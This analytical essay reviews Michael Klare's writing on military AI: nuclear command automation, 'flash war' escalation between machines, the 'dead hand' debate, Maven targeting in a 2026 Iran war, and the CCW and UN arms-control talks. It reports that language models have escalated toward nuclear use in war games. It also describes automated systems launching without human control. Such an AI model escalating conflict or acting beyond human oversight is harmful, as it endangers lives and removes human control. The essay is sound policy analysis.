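Klare doubts that AI could do the job well. A program may fail to distinguish enemy troops moving to attack from troops changing shifts, and an enemy can feed it false signals. Machine learning also relies on finding patterns in large numbers of examples, but the only nuclear weapons ever used in war are the two bombs dropped on Japan. Developers would have to train the software on simulations, and no one knows whether leaders in a real crisis would behave as they do in a war game.

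Klare cites Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false warning of attack in 1983, and says that machines are incapable of such doubts. This is overstated, because engineers can write software that reports a confidence level or withholds an alarm until a second sensor confirms it. But they would have to decide in advance how much doubt was enough to withhold an alarm, and they would be guessing because they have no real attacks to learn from.

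Keeping a person in Petrov's role may not be enough either, because of automation bias. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning unless something else confirmed it. In the simulator, they believed the warning without confirmation. Afterward they told the experimenters that there had been confirming evidence, though there was none. So people may not notice that they have stopped checking. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that a future Petrov might fail to use his judgment, or might not be there at all.

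The article's worst case is a "flash war", an idea Klare takes from Scharre. It is modeled on the stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone understands why. In a flash war, one country's software misclassifies routine movements as preparations to attack and puts missiles on alert. The other country's software detects the alert, classifies it as confirmation of an attack and does the same. Each step seems to justify the next, until a person or a machine launches missiles. This can happen only if both sides let machines order at least the preparations. A rule that only a president may authorize a launch would not prevent the early steps, and the president would have to decide after the machines had made the threat look real.

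### The argument over a "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that AI should be able to order a nuclear launch. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might leave a president at most six minutes to decide, compared with about 30 for intercontinental missiles. The president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct it. This goes further than the Soviet Union's Perimeter, the system usually called the Dead Hand, because the American system would act on its own assessment while the attack was still in flight. Perimeter was meant for use after Moscow had been destroyed, and according to Klare it passed authority to launch officers.

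Klare quotes the proposal without its qualifications. Lowther and McGiffin offered three other solutions: building forces that could survive a first strike, attacking first on good intelligence, or threatening rivals with equally short warning until they agreed to negotiate. They wrote that AI was no panacea and had failed many times. They also said they mainly wanted the problem of time recognized, whichever solution the country chose. Field nevertheless thought they clearly preferred the AI option, and the title of their article supports this.

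The United States does not have to respond to a nuclear attack within minutes, because its missile submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. For this reason, Horowitz thought the country could tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting a first strike and the deaths of many Americans. That is true, but launching sooner would not stop missiles already on their way.

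O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, also disputed the premise. On a long flight the Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more warning of it, even if they could not tell where it would land. He accepted that submarines near the coast could threaten Washington with missiles, but that threat was decades old. He added that a war would destroy many of the sensors the software relied on. He thought AI could help analysts sort intelligence, but presidents could gain time more safely with mobile command posts or a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. The retired admiral James Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposed giving the president the option of a delayed response.

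Klare and the supporters of automation agreed about the speed of the new weapons. But the more accurate flight times support his argument against automation better than his own figure does, because a glider that could cross 2,000 miles in five minutes would strengthen the case for letting a computer respond.

Klare's main source against the proposal was Shanahan, who still ran the Pentagon's AI center at the time. At a conference in September 2019, Shanahan said that he had read the "Dead Hand" article and that his immediate answer was "No. We do not." His refusal carried weight because he was, by his own account, the Pentagon's strongest supporter of AI. Although Shanahan agreed with Klare about nuclear launch, he disagreed with him about treaties, in a part of the speech that Klare omits. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), Shanahan said that he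 disliked the term "arms control" for AI, which he saw as largely a commercial technology, and preferred to start with international norms.

### What has happened to AI in nuclear command since

The proposal to automate nuclear launches has little visible support today. In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, held the *PONI Live Debate* on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that nobody on either side wanted AI to decide on a nuclear strike.

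Observers disagree about how far AI has entered the rest of the system. In September 2025 Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Yet in September 2026 Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to both nuclear command and conventional systems. Part of the disagreement may be about where nuclear command begins. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches.

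Shanahan has moved closer to Klare's concern about connected networks. In Shanahan (2026), *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, a speech at an Arms Control Association event on September 11, he said that the most consequential risks might come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. In his 2025 article, he explained how an error in an intelligence or conventional targeting system could pass from one program to the next until it reached people deciding about nuclear weapons, who might not know that AI had been involved. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

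AI may even worsen the overload it was supposed to cure. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. By contrast, the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president now has only a few minutes and little chance to consider alternatives, and suggests that good software might allow a more careful choice. That would depend on how well the software performs in a real nuclear crisis, and nobody can test it in one.

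Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether AI belonged in nuclear command, control and communications (*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, 2025). Governments often promise human control, but *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that they do not share a definition of it.

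### The plan of December 2020

Klare thought that existing diplomacy was missing the danger of escalation. The CCW talks dealt with civilians, UN discussions on cyberspace dealt with critical infrastructure, and the Pentagon's AI principles dealt with safety and reliability. He wanted a framework strategy, meaning a set of separate measures with a common aim. No single treaty could cover drones, missiles, computer networks and decision software, and the major powers were barely talking about nuclear matters anyway. He therefore put the easiest steps first, in what he called an approximate order:

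1. **Awareness-building.** Researchers would study the risks and bring them to policymakers. Klare suggested congressional hearings and more conferences like one that Germany's foreign ministry had held in November 2020.
2. **Unofficial talks.** Scientists and arms control experts from China, Russia and the United States would meet without their governments ("Track 2") to work out practical limits. Government advisers and former officials would join later ("Track 1.5"), so that the proposals reached people in power.
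3. **Strategic stability talks.** Serving officials and military officers would learn how their rivals saw the same dangers. The United States and Russia had held such talks without concrete results, and Klare wanted China included or a separate American dialogue with it.
4. **Unilateral restraint.** Each country would adopt safeguards of its own and hope that others copied them. Acton had proposed internal barriers against launching a cyberattack on an enemy's nuclear command by accident or in haste. Klare wanted something similar for decision-support systems.
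5. **Agreements between states.** These would start as nonbinding pledges, a code of conduct for military AI and exchanges of information, including each side's rules for delegating decisions to machines. Binding treaties would follow as trust grew.

For the binding stage Klare put these limits first:

- a ban on attacking another state's nuclear command systems, whether through cyberspace or with missiles, especially hypersonic ones
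- measures to prevent swarm attacks on missile submarines, mobile launchers and other second-strike forces
- strict limits on automated systems that could inform or start major battlefield decisions, with people in ultimate control

This list omits the test moratorium and the caps on hypersonic missiles from June 2019. Klare now concentrated on what countries did with their weapons, which makes sense because many kinds of missile can hit a command center. But entanglement makes his first limit harder to follow. A country that promised to spare nuclear command systems would also have to spare those shared with conventional forces, which it has strong military reasons to attack, unless its rival separated the nuclear and conventional networks. Klare does not say whether the attacker should spare the shared systems or the rival should separate them, and Hyten's comments suggest that the United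 States was integrating its own networks more closely.

In one of the early pledges, the nuclear powers would promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command. Acton accepted that nobody could verify this pledge in the traditional way, but argued that it would still be "enforceable" because each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate. The threat of retaliation might well deter a government in peacetime. The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against stealing commercial secrets through cyberspace is a partial precedent. Klare reports much dispute over how far China complied, but general agreement that Chinese spying of this kind fell for a time.

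The pledge would be harder to rely on in a crisis. Planted software is designed to stay hidden, and a third party could plant it to make a rival look guilty. A government that found it would have to decide whether to retaliate against the other side's nuclear command, the kind of attack the pledge was meant to prevent.

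## 2021–2026: the military AI race and the fate of Klare's proposals

Klare proposed that the major powers slow down, but his articles since 2021 have mostly reported them speeding up, which he attributes to rivalry. He was already describing an "autonomy race" in March 2019. In 2020 he quoted American and Chinese doctrines that mirrored each other, so that each side's plans gave the other a reason to hurry. He saw the same haste in two steps the Pentagon took in 2023.

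### An arms race or a competition to adopt

The first step was the Pentagon's January 2023 revision of its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Klare told Breaking Defense that the new text might sound like extra layers of control, but he thought it was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what criteria they had to satisfy. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that the revision made the rules clearer but thought it changed little of substance. Klare's reading is plausible, since a clear procedure is easier to get through than a vague one. Researchers could test it against the record of approvals, but the Pentagon does not discuss that record. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official at a briefing for campaigners would not say whether any weapon had gone through the review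 required by the 2012 directive.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. As Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, she argued that China had more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States should answer with large numbers of small, cheap machines it could afford to lose. Klare doubted the timetable. The project furthest along was the Air Force's drone for accompanying crewed fighters, but the Air Force had announced no plans to mass-produce it. The Navy had requested $757 million over three years to develop uncrewed ships, but no money to buy any for service.

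In *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer* (2023), written for a wider public that October, Klare treated the delays as minor. He was more worried that Replicator would "ignite a major new global arms race with China and Russia" and fill battlefields with more drones than human commanders could manage, and that a side facing catastrophic defeat might then turn to nuclear weapons. Hicks's speeches support only part of this. She justified Replicator as a response to the size of China's conventional forces, not to any Chinese lead in autonomous weapons. The race Klare feared would begin only if China and Russia answered in kind, which was a forecast in 2023.

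Paul Scharre, whose book Klare drew on for much of his early case, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military AI competition. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he said that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the American defense budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which having the technology first matters less than working out how to use it. A country that pauses in an arms race falls behind, but if the advantage goes to whoever uses the technology best, time spent on testing may help a country win. The Pentagon would then have selfish reasons to do some of what Klare asks.

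The budget figure is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because software that costs far less than ships or aircraft can still speed up a whole army's decisions. Scharre shares much of Klare's fear. In the same interview, he warned of an "arms race in speed" in which armed forces hand decisions to machines because a rival's machines are faster. Klare had used that phrase as a title in 2019. Scharre disagrees with him mainly about the timing and the remedy, since he expects the change to take decades and considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

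### What *Assessing the Dangers* adds

Klare puts the race at the center of *Assessing the Dangers*, the February 2023 report that collects his earlier features. He compares the present with the two world wars, in which he says the powers rushed new technology into weapons before considering the consequences. He calls for a slower pace and argues that the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and its 2022 plan for applying them, do not go far enough. His recommendations are nearly the same as those he made in December 2020.

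The most important addition is a concession in Klare's report, described in DefenseScoop's *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns*, that China and Russia are very unlikely to accept formal measures, even if the United States is willing. That makes the last stage of his plan unrealistic for now. American restraint and talks remain, but it is hard to persuade a government that thinks it is in a race to accept either. Klare replies that without limits the risks will grow ever faster, which is a good reason to want an agreement but does not show how to get one.

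That same month the United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Klare called its principles commendable but said that any state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". States could do the same with the nonbinding pledges in his own plan. His objection is stronger if Washington meant the declaration to replace a treaty. His colleague Shannon Bugos suspected something similar and attributed the declaration to the growing support for a binding ban.

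### Maven and the war on Iran

The war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was Klare's first large example of AI used in an American campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. The system grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video for militant hideouts.

Maven now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how officers use the system to select and strike targets. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. An officer then selects a target, and the program ranks the available aircraft or missiles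 by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they would need. The officer orders the strike from the same screen. Klare adds that the system can process damage reports afterward and produce a new target list within minutes.

By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 342 a day or one every four minutes. This rate does not show how long people reviewed each target, because reviewers work in parallel. Ten teams working around the clock could have spent about 42 minutes on each target, and a hundred teams about seven hours. Planners may also have approved many fixed sites, such as radar stations and headquarters, before the war. The White House total does not include the number of reviewers or the time each of them spent, which are needed to judge how carefully they checked the targets.

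Maven's effect on staffing is still a reason to worry. CSIS cites an exercise series in which a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the Pentagon uses the software to cut staff on that scale, each remaining person will have far more to check. CSIS nonetheless says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on people validating the software's labels, and gives no error rates.

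On the first day of the war, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, an American cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and called the strike "human error in wartime".

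Klare's account of the strike is not quite consistent. He says it is unclear whether AI played a role, but in the next sentence he says the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, which would mean AI played some role. He appears to attribute the claim about the list to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, though the sentence could also be read as his own addition.

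The officials' explanation does not settle the question either. A program using an old map will list the school as part of a base, and a reviewer who trusts the program, or looks at the same map, will not notice the error. The legal presumption that a school is civilian does not protect it if nobody checking the target knows that it is a school. But planners could have made the same mistake without any AI. Minab is therefore only weak evidence for the automation bias that Klare's sources expect to cause more such tragedies, though it is strong evidence that outdated data can kill. Investigators could narrow the question by establishing who last checked the site, and how.

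Klare mentions only briefly that Maven had been using Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. He writes that the military barred the company because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. More exactly, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". In the magazine's news item on the dispute, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, Liang (2026) reports that a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. Klare's May article omits the injunction.

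Klare is much blunter in The Nation than in the May report, where he leaves most of the warnings to "many observers" and named experts. Two months earlier, in *AI Goes to War* (2026), he asked whether the military had used Maven to pick targets in the strikes on Iran's leaders and answered that it was "hard to imagine otherwise". He offered no official confirmation, though later statements showed that Maven was in use in the war.

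His nuclear claims there are less well supported. He calls AI in nuclear command the use "deserving of our greatest concern" and says that AI "is being integrated into every aspect of NC3". But the details he gives, from unclassified sources, are of future uses, such as calculating the paths of enemy missiles and generating possible responses for the president. Shanahan's view in 2025 was that no nuclear power was known to intend putting AI directly into NC3, which also counts against "every aspect". Klare's better evidence is that leading language models have tended to escalate in war games, sometimes to nuclear use. This supports his demand for human oversight whether or not the integration has gone as far as he says.

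### Five more years of talks in Geneva

In 2019, Klare hoped the CCW would at least seriously consider a ban, but it has produced no binding rules. Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that CCW members at the December 2021 review conference agreed only to ten more days of expert talks the following year. The experts had reportedly made progress on what a ban might say, but Russia and other opponents stopped them from submitting a report.

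By spring 2023, Klare saw governments dividing into two camps. The United States, the United Kingdom and many of their allies wanted voluntary codes of conduct, while Austria, most Latin American countries and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a binding ban or binding restrictions. In *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, Klare (2023) reverses the order of two meetings, placing a conference in The Hague on February 15–16 after one in Costa Rica on February 23–24. He was more accurate in forecasting a stalemate, which would give developers time to perfect and sell the weapons, and in suggesting that supporters of a treaty might take it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

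The stalemate lasted through the next review conference, in November 2026. Magnus Løvold described the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group. He reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, the "protocol" became an "instrument" containing both binding and nonbinding elements. By 3:30 on the last morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

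Klare usually names Russia and the United States together as the main obstacles, and both resisted binding rules in 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Pentagon a month earlier, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites European diplomats who said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and nonbinding parts, a position that does not fully match either of Klare's camps.

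The result is still a little stronger than the one Klare reported in 2022. The earlier conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", while this one told them to elaborate "an instrument" and report back in 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could also look half empty. Any member can still veto the text, so the gain may come to nothing.

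Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, the course Klare had discussed since 2022. Klare's precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which its supporters adopted by majority at the UN. By October 2025, 74 states had joined it, but none of them has nuclear weapons. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way might set a standard, but it would not bind the countries Klare worries about unless they joined.

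Any treaty would also face the problem of verification, which Klare did not address in his March 2019 article. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests limiting things outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight and payload, or restricting computing hardware. It describes such agreements as difficult but possibly feasible in some cases.

### The votes at the United Nations

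Supporters of limits have done better in the General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind governments. In November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved measures on military AI in general, AI in nuclear command, and autonomous weapons. The full Assembly adopted them on December 1. The table gives votes for and against, with abstentions in parentheses.

| Resolution | First Committee, November 6 | General Assembly, December 1 |
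|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 166–5 (5) | 167–5 (5) |
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8 (44) | 118–9 (44) |
| Autonomous weapons | 156–5 (8) | 164–6 (7) |

The United States and Russia opposed all three in the final vote. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that Washington had supported a similar resolution on military AI the year before, but now objected to the prospect of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. Klare connects this with President Trump's talk of a "race" for global dominance in AI. The connection is reasonable, but Klare makes it himself, and the explanation he quotes does not mention a race. He applies the same reasoning to the American vote on nuclear command, for which he quotes no separate explanation.

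A vote against the resolution did not necessarily mean that a government favored letting machines launch missiles. France and Britain also voted against it in the end, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records, although both have a stated policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution calls for human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, not only over the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear powers to publish their policies on the subject, much as Klare had proposed that they exchange their rules for delegating decisions to machines. It does not address the limit he put first in 2020, a ban on attacking another state's nuclear command.

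The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by a large majority, but it was mild. Stop Killer Robots complains in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that it only encouraged further exchanges and sent the matter back to the CCW, "with a view to future negotiation". A country could vote for it without committing itself to a treaty.

The resolution on military AI led to a three-day meeting of governments and nongovernmental organizations in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, wrote that it was the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices. It was close to the awareness-building that his plan began with. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), thought the talks might grow into a permanent forum but expected the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

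### Washington and Beijing

Klare wanted the United States to talk to China directly, and there has been some movement on this. On November 16, 2024, the two governments affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words with approval. The promise is narrow because it still allows both countries to use AI in the warning and decision-support systems that would shape a president's view of an attack. Klare had expected most of the danger to come from these systems.

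Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is the closest step so far to the official talks in Klare's plan. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement would cover far more than the 2024 promise, but no written statement released after the talks included it.
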